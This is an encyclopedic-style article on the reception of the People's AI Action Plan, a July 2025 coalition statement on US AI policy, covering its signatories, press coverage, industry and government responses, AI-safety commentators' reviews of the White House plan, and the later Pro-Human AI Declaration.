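# Reception and influence of the People's AI Action Plan

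## What the statement said and who signed it

The People's AI Action Plan is a short joint statement on how the United States should govern artificial intelligence. A coalition of labor, consumer, civil-rights, environmental and technology groups published it on 22 July 2025, one day before the White House released its own AI Action Plan. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, convened the coalition with other organizations. The institute called the statement "a direct counter-weight" to President Trump's AI agenda in its launch release.

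### The January order, the moratorium vote and the two plans

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, Trump signed an executive order giving three senior advisers 180 days to write an action plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order also told them to review agencies' actions under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had revoked, and to have agencies suspend or rescind any that hindered this goal. The government then asked the public for ideas and received more than 10,000 responses, according to CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University.

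While the advisers were writing, Congress fought over a related proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI that Republicans had put into their budget bill. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about its effect on state laws on child safety and privacy. She and Senator Ted Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during the final night of voting. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to strike the moratorium, which the Senate passed 99 to 1 early on 1 July.

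The margin slightly overstates support for the cause. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell defended state consumer-protection laws but also looked forward to a new federal framework that would speed up American leadership in AI. Senators who wanted different things could vote for the amendment. The vote was still a clear defeat for the people drafting the White House plan. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) named two of the plan's three authors, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the AI adviser David Sacks, among the moratorium's supporters. The third author was Marco Rubio. Three weeks later, the coalition emphasized the vote. In Public Citizen's *People's AI Action Plan Launches to Provide Counter-Weight*, a copy of the launch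 release, the consumer group's J.B. Branch interpreted it as the public's rejection of further favors to the industry.

The coalition launched its statement on Tuesday 22 July, the day before the White House published its plan. *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025), an Associated Press report, quotes Amba Kak, co-executive director of AI Now, predicting on a call with reporters that day that the plan would come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". The statement therefore responds to the January order, the industry's lobbying and the leaks in the press, and could not respond to specific clauses of the plan.

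The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is 23 pages long and mostly about building and using AI faster. The administration proposed to repeal federal rules that hinder AI, exempt some data-center work from full environmental review, and open federal land to data centers. Agencies would consider "a state's AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funding and might give less to states with heavy regulation, though the administration also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. To keep out what Trump calls "woke AI", the government would buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from its guide to AI risk. The administration also conceded that engineers often cannot explain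 why a model gave a particular answer, and proposed a military-led research program on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), control and robustness. A center within NIST would test the most capable models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and help with biological or nuclear weapons. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. On the day the plan was released, Trump signed three executive orders on data-center permits, AI exports and "woke AI".

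### What the text claims

The mission section of the statement is three short paragraphs long, and its main charge is about who makes the rules: "We can't let Big Tech and Big Oil lobbyists write the rules for AI". In a background note, the coalition supported the charge about Big Tech by citing the industry's push for the moratorium, the policy wish lists that companies had sent in, and the people who wrote the action plan, whom it described as tech leaders with deep ties to Silicon Valley, venture capital and defense technology. The note doesn't mention oil companies. Presumably the signatories were thinking of data centers' power consumption and the administration's support for gas and coal, but they didn't explain the link.

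The charge holds up fairly well for technology companies when compared with the White House plan released a day later. CSET, which did not sign the statement, judged that the clause on state funding closely matched what several major companies had asked for, and that the White House had taken up many ideas from the most prominent respondents. But the plan left out immigration, which Google and others had stressed as a source of AI talent. The evidence on oil is thinner. The administration dismissed "radical climate dogma" and, as CSET noted, left solar and wind out of its energy proposals. This fits the coalition's suspicion but doesn't show that any oil lobbyist influenced the plan.

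The coalition set four aims against this agenda: "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all". It did not define them, but the preceding paragraph gives a list of needs that includes stable jobs, working public institutions, safe online spaces for children, clean and affordable energy, a level playing field for business and relief from tech monopolies. Most of these fit easily under the first three aims. "Security for all" is the hardest to interpret. The text does not connect it with national security, and the closest needs on the list are stable jobs and children's safety online.

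The coalition made its boldest claim in the background note, where it wrote that teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and the communities most affected by AI must drive decisions about where and how it is used, "including the decision that some AI technologies are never used at all". In effect, it wanted these groups to hold a veto, though it named no technology to ban. The sentence directly follows a complaint about AI in immigration and policing, so those uses are the most likely targets. The White House, by contrast, wanted a "try-first" culture across American industry and treated slow adoption as a problem for the government to solve.

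### A plan that leaves the policies to its signatories

Despite its title, the People's AI Action Plan contains few actions, and no bills, agencies, budgets or deadlines. Its mission section ends with the claim that the country *needs* a People's AI Action Plan, and the coalition said the "concrete pathways for this vision will live in the collective work" of the groups that endorse it. The policies are in papers and campaigns that members had mostly produced on their own, which the coalition's website indexed. Common Dreams (2025), a progressive news site, reported that the website featured work from twelve members at launch, including Color of Change, Friends of the Earth, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and National Nurses United.

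*Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan*, for example, describes the contribution of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, as a roadmap on competition policy written with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The two organizations want regulators to block mergers by dominant AI firms and break up their existing exclusive partnerships. They also want structural separation, which would prevent a company that controls one layer of the industry, such as cloud computing, from owning businesses that depend on it. Dominant firms would have to sell computing power to any customer on fair terms and let customers take their data with them when they switch providers. An antitrust agency could act on these proposals, but none of them appears in the statement.

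National Nurses United, a union of registered nurses, focused on AI in hospitals. In the launch release, its president, Cathy Kennedy, objected to patients serving as "guinea pigs" for untested systems. The union supports AI that helps nurses give better care and opposes AI that hospitals use to cut labor costs. Kennedy's comment is a position more than a policy, but it gives a fair idea of how much the signatories' concerns differed, since a nurse could agree with all of it and have no view on cloud-computing mergers.

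The statement probably had to be loosely worded to attract so wide a coalition. Open Markets wants more firms to have access to computing power. Memphis Community Against Pollution, another signatory, blames data centers for environmental damage, and a group called Stop Gen AI also signed. These three would probably struggle to agree on a detailed bill. They could all agree that technology companies should not write the rules, and signing committed them to little else. Some members read more into the text than it contains. Open Markets told its readers that the coalition's call set out three priorities, on competition, oversight and protection from exploitation. These differ from the statement's four aims. The loose wording also makes the statement's influence hard to judge, because a lawmaker could adopt a signatory's proposal without having heard of the People's AI Action Plan.

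### The signatories and their number

The launch release lists 88 organizations as signatories. Most of their combined membership comes from unions: the Service Employees International Union, the teachers' union AFT, the Writers Guild of America East and the American Association of University Professors. Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America and the American Economic Liberties Project, which work on consumer protection and corporate power, also signed. The civil-rights groups include Color of Change, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the National Organization for Women and New Disabled South. Friends of the Earth and the Center for Biological Diversity signed, as did local environmental groups in Memphis, Georgia and northwest Indiana.

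Other signatories work mainly on technology. EPIC, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Center for Democracy & Technology are digital-rights groups with long records in Washington. Data & Society, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute study the social effects of AI. The more miscellaneous signatories include Mothers Against Media Addiction, a church media ministry, a university digital-humanities lab and the newsletter *Blood in the Machine*. Neither the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, nor the American Civil Liberties Union is on the list.

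Sources disagree about how many groups signed, mostly because of timing. The Associated Press revised its figure within a day in O'Brien and Swenson's (2025) *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' ditches Biden guardrails, 'red tape'*. The highest number comes from the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects, in *People's AI Action Plan*.

| Source | When | Signatories |
| --- | --- | --- |
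| AI Now Institute, launch release | 22 July 2025 | "90+", with 88 names |
| O'Brien and Swenson, first story | 23 July, morning | 95 |
| O'Brien and Swenson, second story | 23 July, afternoon | more than 100 |
| MeriTalk, a government-technology news site | the same week | more than 80 |
| AI Now Institute, podcast interview | undated | "now over 100" |
| Civic Tech Field Guide | entry last changed March 2026 | 130+ |

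The 88 names are almost certainly incomplete. National Nurses United is quoted in the release and appears on the website, but it is not on the list. New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025) announced on launch day that the think tank's technology program had signed, but that program is not listed either. Adding those two brings the total to 90, and a few more late signers would account for the 95. "More than 90" is therefore the safe description of the total at launch. MeriTalk's "more than 80" appears to be a count of the published names. By Wednesday afternoon the coalition had apparently passed 100. The directory's "130+" is harder to check because its entry names no signatories. The entry repeats a sentence from the launch release with a new number, so the later figure probably comes from the coalition itself.

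### AI ethics, AI safety and who was absent

Public advocacy on AI risks tends to fall into two camps. AI-ethics advocacy deals with harms that AI systems and companies cause now, such as discrimination, surveillance, job losses and concentrated corporate power. AI-safety advocacy deals with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as its use in making weapons or a loss of human control over it. Academic research divides along similar lines. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses much the same definitions to sort research papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of the two literatures and found that labor and the environment were far more prominent in ethics research, while words for catastrophic risk appeared only in safety research.

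The border between AI safety and AI ethics is partly a matter of choice. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against any sharp line between catastrophic harms and the rest. There is also some hostility between the two sides. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) recounts that critics on the ethics side think speculation about unlikely disasters draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Critics on the safety side complain that the remedies ethics researchers propose are not tractable.

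By these definitions, the statement is entirely AI-ethics advocacy. The coalition used "unsafe AI technologies" to mean systems in schools, workplaces and hospitals and on children's screens. It mentioned neither weapons nor loss of control. The White House plan had more for readers concerned mainly with catastrophic risk, including model testing, interpretability research and DNA screening.

None of the 88 organizations on the signatory list has catastrophic risk from AI as its main concern, which fits the statement's text. Three of the better-known groups that do, the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, are absent. The closest to an exception is the Global Network Against Weapons and Nuclear Power in Space, which focuses on the militarization of space. There is no record of whether the conveners invited any safety groups, and some may have signed later.

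The absence does not show a refusal to work together. On 23 July, a day after the statement, a large group of organizations wrote to Trump opposing federal preemption of state AI laws, meaning federal action that overrides those laws or stops states from passing them. At least 35 of the statement's 88 signatories signed this letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), as did Encode AI, a youth-led group that campaigns on both catastrophic risks and present harms. Most of the letter concerns discrimination, deepfakes and children's safety, but its signatories also warned that unregulated AI could help in "the production of biological weapons". Many of the same groups therefore endorsed a catastrophic-risk argument just after publishing a statement that had none. The letter had the narrower purpose of defending states' power to regulate, and citing both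 kinds of harm helped make that case.

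## News coverage and the replies of industry and government

The coalition had one day, 22 July 2025, before the White House plan dominated the news, and at least three outlets ran pieces about the statement. *Consumer protection, tech groups launch their own AI action plan* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, consists of a two-sentence summary and the coalition's release. Common Dreams ran a full article that quoted most of the mission section, along with posts by EPIC and the Open Markets Institute. The rest of the article covered leaks about the White House plan. ConsumerAffairs' *2025 Internet News* (2025) includes a shorter item that follows the launch release closely.

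From 23 July, most articles that mentioned the statement were about something else and gave it one paragraph as the opposing view. The Associated Press probably gave it the widest circulation, since other outlets reprint the agency's stories. Fortune (2025) carried the morning version of the agency's story and later the afternoon rewrite by O'Brien and Swenson. Both versions mention the coalition late, after a passage on venture capitalists' disagreements about regulation, and call the statement a "resolution". In the afternoon version, Amba Kak of AI Now predicted that the other side would answer "But what about China?" whenever people asked about jobs, air, water or children.

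By the evening, *Trump reveals 'AI Action Plan' shaped by tech lobbyists* (O'Brien, Swenson and Binkley, 2025) had replaced Kak with J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, who called the White House plan a "sellout" and warned of higher electricity bills. The change is understandable, because Kak had been guessing about a document that Branch could now criticize directly. But it left only one paragraph about the statement in a long article, and that paragraph quoted eight words of it.

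CNN's wire story, *Trump’s AI plan* by Eadicicco and Duffy, similarly gave the coalition one paragraph and named three signatories: EPIC, the Writers Guild of America East and AI Now.

### How accurately reporters described the statement

Tech Brew's *4 takeaways from Trump’s sweeping new ‘AI Action Plan’* introduced the coalition right after reporting that "nonprofits focused on AI safety" had criticized the White House plan. That description does not fit the signatories, none of which works mainly on catastrophic risk. The mistake is easy to make because the coalition itself had complained of "unsafe AI technologies", and Eadicicco and Duffy used "AI safety" just as loosely, to cover worries about jobs and children. But the label obscures a real disagreement over the White House plan. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who is concerned about the "big risks" of the most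 advanced models, welcomed the plan's provisions on biosecurity, interpretability and testing, but objected to its treatment of state laws. His comment appears in Iyer's (2025) collection of responses, *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*.

The local news site behind Mahomet Daily's *Trump Administration Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan Sparking Concerns Over Deregulation* went much further astray. It credited the coalition with a whole legislative program:

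- safety testing before deployment
- antitrust action to break up AI monopolies
- data-portability rules
- environmental assessments for data centers
- bias audits and transparency reports
- a right to sue over algorithmic discrimination

None of these policies are in the joint text. Some resemble what individual members wanted. The Open Markets roadmap covers data portability, and Color Of Change (2025) called on Congress to require bias audits. The writer may have compiled the list from the coalition's website, but cited no source. The article contains more policy than the other coverage, but the coalition had not adopted the program it describes.

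ConsumerAffairs was inaccurate in smaller ways. It called the needs listed in the statement "demands" and added transparency, which the joint text does not mention. It also condensed two sentences by Cathy Kennedy, the nurses' union president, into one and presented the result as a direct quotation. MeriTalk avoided these problems by quoting the statement at length. It then gave "individual statements" from organizations, starting with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU had not signed the joint statement, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for a member.

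Jones (2025) gave the most accurate short description in Semafor's *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump’s AI agenda*, writing that the statement "doesn't offer any specific policy guidance". Jones counted six sentences in it, but the AI Now Institute's copy has five.

| Outlet | Main subject | Space for the statement | Proposals discussed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLex | The statement | The whole item | None in the summary |
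| Common Dreams | The statement | More than half | None, but lists members whose work is on the website |
| ConsumerAffairs | The statement | The whole item | General aims, presented as demands |
| Associated Press (O'Brien and colleagues) | White House plan | One paragraph, then a signatory's reaction | None |
| CNN (Eadicicco and Duffy) | White House plan | One paragraph | None |
| Tech Brew | White House plan | One sentence and a quotation | None |
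| MeriTalk | Reactions to the White House plan | Three paragraphs | None |
| Semafor (Jones) | Third Way's agenda | One paragraph | None, and says there are none |
| Mahomet Daily | White House plan | About half | Several, none of them in the joint text |

The statement contained no program for reporters to discuss, but the members' papers were available on the coalition's website. Reporters also largely missed the boldest idea in the release, that affected communities could decide not to use some AI technologies at all. ConsumerAffairs softened it to "limiting" AI in coercive settings. AI Now's other co-director, Sarah Myers West, explained the idea in a press analysis that the AI Now Institute excerpted on its website. She said the effort centered on the public's say in "whether and under what conditions this technology gets used".

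The statement reached national wire services within a day, and reporters treated it as representing organized opposition. Publishing early evidently helped, because anyone writing about the White House plan on deadline had a critical quotation ready. Such coverage is good evidence of the statement's visibility and how it was framed, but not of whether it persuaded anybody. That would require something like a poll, or a lawmaker who changed position and cited the statement as a reason.

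### What the signatories said on 23 July

Many signatories also put out their own reactions after seeing the White House plan, and reporters could use those instead of the statement. In *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*, written for ABC News, Steakin (2025) quoted Public Citizen calling the plan "a corporate giveaway" but did not mention the statement. Iyer's collection includes six signatories, counting Demand Progress, whose education fund had signed. None of them mentions the statement in the passages Iyer chose.

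Two groups promoted the joint statement in their own releases. *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, cites the statement, but only after criticizing clauses in the White House plan that nobody could have addressed on 22 July. One directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, to review Biden-era enforcement actions and set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Color Of Change opened its release with the statement but, like reporters, read into the short text what it expected to find. It said the statement "acknowledges" that AI will raise grocery costs, threaten data privacy and spread misinformation, though the statement mentions none of these. It also wrote as if the groups had come together on the day of the White House plan.

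Other signatories did not mention the statement in their own responses. In *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America attacked the use of federal land for "dirty data centers" and found nothing to praise. Public Citizen's Branch was just as hostile, accusing the administration of railing against "woke AI" while paying for an antisemitic chatbot from Elon Musk's company.

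Public Knowledge's response was more mixed. In *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, Nicholas Garcia called the White House plan a handout to entrenched companies but approved of its support for model evaluations, open models, and research on interpretability and control. He thought some of the experts' messages in the public comments had reached the White House. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the plan a "missed opportunity" but also listed "some positive elements", including evaluations and security. AI-safety writers praised much the same provisions. Garcia's and Jain's comments are somewhat at odds with the launch release's claim that "Big Tech interests" wrote the White House plan.

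The most common complaint was that the clause on federal funding revived the moratorium on state AI laws. EPIC and the Consumer Federation made this complaint, and Emily Peterson-Cassin of Demand Progress called the clause a "zombie AI moratorium". But the ACLU and Consumer Reports, which are not on the signatory list, raised the same objection, so the agreement probably stems more from the 99 to 1 vote than from the statement. The statement is more likely to have influenced KD Chavez of the Climate Justice Alliance, who warned of "Big Tech and Big Oil" teaming up. The statement also pairs the two, although the alliance had signed it and may well have been using the phrase already.

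### Industry

Technology companies welcomed the White House plan. Tech Brew reported that Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, the heads of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, spoke in support of it at the unveiling. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, also praised it. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, liked the idea that government should help the private sector where it can "but otherwise, get out of the way".

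The following day the White House published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan*, a collection of more than 50 endorsements from companies, trade groups and think tanks. None of them mentions the statement, and neither do the industry comments in MeriTalk and in Iyer's collection. The closest to a reply is a remark about "activist-driven overreach" by Neil Bradley of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, but he was describing the regulatory landscape in general, and there is no reason to think he had the coalition in mind.

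Little can be inferred from this silence. The White House was collecting praise, and companies have little reason to draw attention to their critics. The statement also contained little specific for a trade group to rebut. A company may have replied to it elsewhere.

The endorsements are more useful as evidence on the statement's main charge, that lobbyists were writing the rules. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said many of the recommendations reflected its own submission to the government. The Business Software Alliance and a wholesalers' association said much the same about theirs. These statements support the coalition's account of the technology industry, though companies were not the only ones with this kind of influence, since Garcia, a critic, also saw experts' comments reflected in the plan.

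The White House's collection offers better evidence about oil than the coalition did. Chevron's chief executive, Mike Wirth, praised the administration for streamlining permits and "unleashing American energy". The National Mining Association welcomed the protection of coal plants, and the Oil and Gas Workers Association summarized the order on data centers as "Demand = Drilling". These statements show that fossil-fuel producers expected to benefit, but not that they wrote any of the plan.

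Kak's prediction about China was largely accurate. Meta, the trade group TechNet and several others in the collection cited the need to beat China to justify the plan.

### The White House, Democrats and Third Way

None of the administration officials in this coverage addressed the coalition. Common Dreams quoted White House spokesperson Victoria LaCivita promising a "strong, specific, and actionable" roadmap, but she had said this to Axios about earlier leaks. Eadicicco and Duffy followed their paragraph on the coalition with a senior official's remark that the public responses to the government's request had come from "diverse" individuals and sectors. The remark may have been a routine point from a briefing. Its placement makes it look like a rebuttal of the charge that only industry had a say, but the reporters did not present it as one.

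At the unveiling that evening, Trump moved further from the coalition's position by calling for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states regulating this industry", which would preempt state law on a much larger scale than the funding clause.

Democratic legislators also criticized the White House plan, mostly for different reasons than the coalition's. Senator Edward J. Markey of Massachusetts wrote to the heads of six AI companies to attack the order on "woke AI" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Markey says Trump’s AI Action Plan and Executive Order are “factually baseless”*, 2025). He pointed out that Musk's chatbot Grok had said its developer tried to make it appeal to the right. The coalition's statement does not mention political bias in chatbots. Scott Wiener, a California state senator with an AI safety bill before the legislature, was closer to the coalition on one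 point, telling Tech Brew that the administration was "bullying" states. He also welcomed what he saw as bipartisan agreement on faster innovation and on safety research. Neither man cited the statement in these comments, though a legislator could have endorsed it in a newsletter or a hearing that these outlets didn't report.

The New Democrat Coalition, a center-left caucus of House Democrats, published its own agenda on 24 July. Its *New Dems Release Innovation Agenda to Unleash American Potential* (2025) names Sam Liccardo of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Brittany Pettersen of Colorado as leaders of the work. Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025) described the agenda as an alternative roadmap for regulation and competition. The coalition shared the administration's emphasis on innovation and, according to Axios, recognized that Democrats had lost valuable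 allies in Silicon Valley. The signatories of the People's AI Action Plan, by contrast, wanted "relief from the tech monopolies".

Third Way, a center-left think tank, had taken a similar line a day earlier. In *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, Sexton accused Republicans of a "fanatical allegiance to deregulation" but also complained that Democrats had become skeptical of technology and hostile to it. Jones reported that Third Way wanted Democrats to set aside federal land for data centers, attract foreign AI talent, and adopt robots for park management and public sanitation. Sexton thought the two parties could agree on laws against deepfake pornography and synthetic child abuse material. Both the White House and Third Way supported the land proposal, which the Consumer Federation attacked. The Service Employees International Union, the statement's largest union signatory, represents many public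 workers and would presumably have been reluctant to support the use of robots. Democrats who wanted specific proposals that week could find them more easily in Third Way's agenda than in the coalition's statement, though some conflicted with the statement's aims.

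## How AI-safety commentators responded

AI-safety writers liked the White House plan much better than the coalition did. They had expected worse, and the plan contained several things they wanted. They didn't mention the coalition's statement in their main reviews of the plan.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks advanced AI could well end in human extinction, wrote the longest review, *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, which went through the plan heading by heading. He most liked the federal testing of advanced models for national-security risks and the tighter enforcement of export controls on AI chips, which might include checks on the chips' location. The research program on interpretability and control pleasantly surprised him. He thought the DNA-screening rules were very helpful but far from sufficient. Elsewhere he mostly complained that provisions were too weak. His two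 main worries were the rules on ideological bias and the clause that could cut funding to states that regulate AI. The executive order on "woke AI" eased the first worry, since a vendor can comply by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt (the standing instructions its developer gives it).

Mowshowitz disliked the rhetoric, which he found hostile and lacking any mention of the most important dangers. A week later he called the plan's reception almost universally positive, but worried that officials would take praise for the proposals as praise for the rhetoric about a race America must win.

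Other safety writers reached similar verdicts. The AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* that almost everyone its writer had spoken to that week was pleasantly surprised. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with much of the plan. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, thought the plan took steps in the right direction but missed an opportunity to discuss loss of control. Bullock (2025) listed the testing of frontier models first in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*.

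The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* was more mixed. It welcomed eight sets of safety policies but raised five concerns: the plan's hostility to state legislation, its partisan idea of bias, its support for models that anyone can download, its readiness to export AI widely, and its description of AI as a zero-sum race with China.

In *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Frazier (2025) wrote that the safety community "generally applauded" the plan. He relied on informal evidence from social media and several days of AI-related happy hours on Capitol Hill, but his account matches Transformer's reporting.

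### What each side was judging

The safety writers compared the plan with what they thought this administration might do. Transformer described expectations as "rock bottom", and Mowshowitz found it hard to imagine the people who had to approve the plan accepting a much better one. The coalition instead asked who had written the plan and who would be harmed by lost jobs, higher bills and dirtier air. People could agree on the facts about the plan and still reach opposite verdicts, depending on which of these tests they used.

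Transformer took some comfort that neither Trump nor his AI Action Plan had proposed a full moratorium on state laws. Several signatories of the People's AI Action Plan, however, saw the clause on state funding in Trump's plan as a return of the moratorium.

The safety writers' praise also does little to refute the charge that industry wrote the White House plan. Most of the provisions they liked would have the government do research or testing, which an AI company could easily welcome, and Transformer pointed out that companies would still have no obligation to evaluate their own models. Export controls are the best counterexample, because chipmakers' lobbyists are unlikely to have asked for the location checks that the plan endorsed exploring. In the same week, trade groups were calling the requirements of the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking AI chips, "burdensome".

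Some of the disagreement was about policy, and few signatories would have agreed with all of Mowshowitz's positions. He approved of removing references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from the government's guide to AI risk. He thought the Federal Trade Commission was being obstructive, whereas EPIC objected to the review of the commission's enforcement actions. He was not worried about modest changes to clean-air and clean-water rules, and he doubted that government could do much about AI's effect on jobs.

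The sharpest conflict was over which state laws to protect. Mowshowitz thought the funding clause would be "great" if it applied to bills on algorithmic discrimination, or rules that obstruct data centers, but not to New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. That would be close to the worst outcome for a civil-rights group like Color Of Change, which wanted mandatory bias audits. So although both camps disliked the clause, a narrower version could have divided them.

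Both sides also rejected a trade-off between safety and innovation, but they drew opposite conclusions about the administration. In its launch release, the AI Now Institute accused Trump's January order of setting up "a false choice" between the two. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI told Transformer that people liked the administration's finished plan because the people who wrote it understood that the two don't conflict. Bullock had read that plan, while the coalition was responding to an order and some leaks. They also meant different things by safety, and the plan's model-testing clauses hardly touch the hospital and school systems that worried the coalition.

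Frazier's criticism was the closest to the coalition's. He wrote that the plan spread decisions across dozens of agencies without clear democratic oversight and favored expert judgment over public input. He also thought the plan's survival might depend on the public not caring much about AI, and that job losses or a visible failure could turn people against it. The coalition could have used both points, but Frazier did not connect them with its statement.

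### Why the reviews left the statement out

Disagreement is a poor explanation for the silence, because Mowshowitz and the Center for AI Safety both quoted critics they only partly agreed with. Both quoted the congressional Democrats' response, Mowshowitz at length. He conceded part of it and said the Democrats' points about energy costs mostly missed the mark.

A more plausible reason is that the statement contained no proposals. Mowshowitz said at the start that he would concentrate on proposals and try to ignore rhetoric. But the safety writers also passed over the members' more detailed responses of 23 July. No signatory appears in the reviews by Mowshowitz, Frazier, Transformer or the Center for AI Safety, not even Public Knowledge, which was among the best to quote for anyone looking for common ground.

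It seems most likely that the two groups were not reading each other. Mowshowitz drew mainly on AI researchers, policy analysts and officials, many of them posting on social media. All four people Transformer quoted on the plan worked for organizations concerned with AI safety or AI law. The only unfavorable response Frazier named was a *New York Times* headline, although the Associated Press had covered the statement that week.

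The gap was probably narrower among lobbyists, judging by the joint letter to Trump about state laws. A safety writer may well have discussed the statement on a podcast or in a thread, where much of that week's argument happened.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Within eight months, ten of the coalition's members had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside some of the main AI-safety groups. The declaration came out of several workshops and a meeting in New Orleans, held on 26–28 January according to the Future of Life Institute's copy. The institute helped coordinate the project and announced the declaration on 4 March.

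The declaration contains 33 principles, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34. They cover five themes: human control, concentration of power, family and childhood, individual liberty, and corporate accountability. The most far-reaching would prohibit developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Others would require an off-switch for powerful systems, testing of chatbots for risks such as increased suicidal thoughts, and criminal penalties for executives in some cases of serious harm.

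Much of the rest would have fitted into the coalition's statement.

| Subject | The statement, July 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry influence | Lobbyists must not write the rules | No "undue influence" by AI companies over the rules |
| Monopolies | Relief from tech monopolies | No AI monopolies |
| Who decides | Workers, parents and affected communities | Major changes to work and society need democratic support |
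| Children | Safe online spaces | Several principles, including limits on emotional attachment to chatbots |
| Air, water and energy | Prominent | Absent |
| Immigration and policing | In the background note | Absent |
| Superintelligence and loss of control | Absent | Prominent |

The ten organizations on both lists are the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen, the Economic Security Project, the Tech Oversight Project, TechEquity, the Demand Progress Education Fund, Open MIC, the Tech Justice Law Project, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, and AI for the People. The campaign group Ekō is not among the organizations, but one of its staff members signed as an individual. AI Now is also missing, though its co-founder Meredith Whittaker, who now runs the Signal Foundation, signed in her own name.

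Ten out of 88 is a modest overlap, and most of the ten work on corporate power, technology policy or consumer protection. None is an environmental group, which makes sense because the declaration leaves out data centers' pollution and power use. Color Of Change and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law are also absent, and the declaration has no principle on discrimination. Its individual endorsers include Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, which may have put some groups off. Others may never have been invited.

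AI-safety commentators had moved further. Kleinman and Steinhauser, who had both liked parts of the White House plan in July 2025, signed a declaration that opposes corporate welfare and regulatory capture. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's announcement, quotes the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, warning of extraordinary power passing to "a handful of billionaires and their machines". The coalition had used much the same language about "tech billionaires", but many politicians talk this way, so Aguirre did not necessarily get it from the coalition.

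The declaration's organizers also published a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. However, respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a survey statement, and other polls suggest that people rank the risk from superintelligence well below their other worries about AI.

### Arguments over an alliance

Some activists had already marched together. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI's British branch and a grassroots group called Pull the Plug led a protest past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and called it the largest protest yet to focus on AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* described it as the start of a coalition between the safety and ethics camps, and noted that a PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people. The main demand,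 that chief executives publicly support a pause in developing advanced AI, still came from the safety camp.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the fullest case for going further. ("Normies" are people outside the AI safety community.) For years the field relied on experts talking privately to officials and executives, which the article says left public anger to populist politicians and industry lobbyists. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for the campaign group Humans First, argued that persuasion alone would never match the industry's money, so safety advocates need allies with members and votes. He expects concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers to mobilize people. He thinks these concerns stem from the same problem that worries safety advocates, which is that a few unaccountable executives and investors are gathering enormous power.

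The numbers mostly support McCoy's point about turnout. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the largest AI-safety protest with town halls on data centers, some of which were so crowded that organizers had to move them outdoors. It also cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, which found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more campaigning about existential risk. According to Transformer, existential risk ranked last among AI concerns in every demographic group Seismic polled. This is a good argument for talking about other harms first, but it doesn't show that people who turn up to oppose a data center will go on to support limits on superintelligence.

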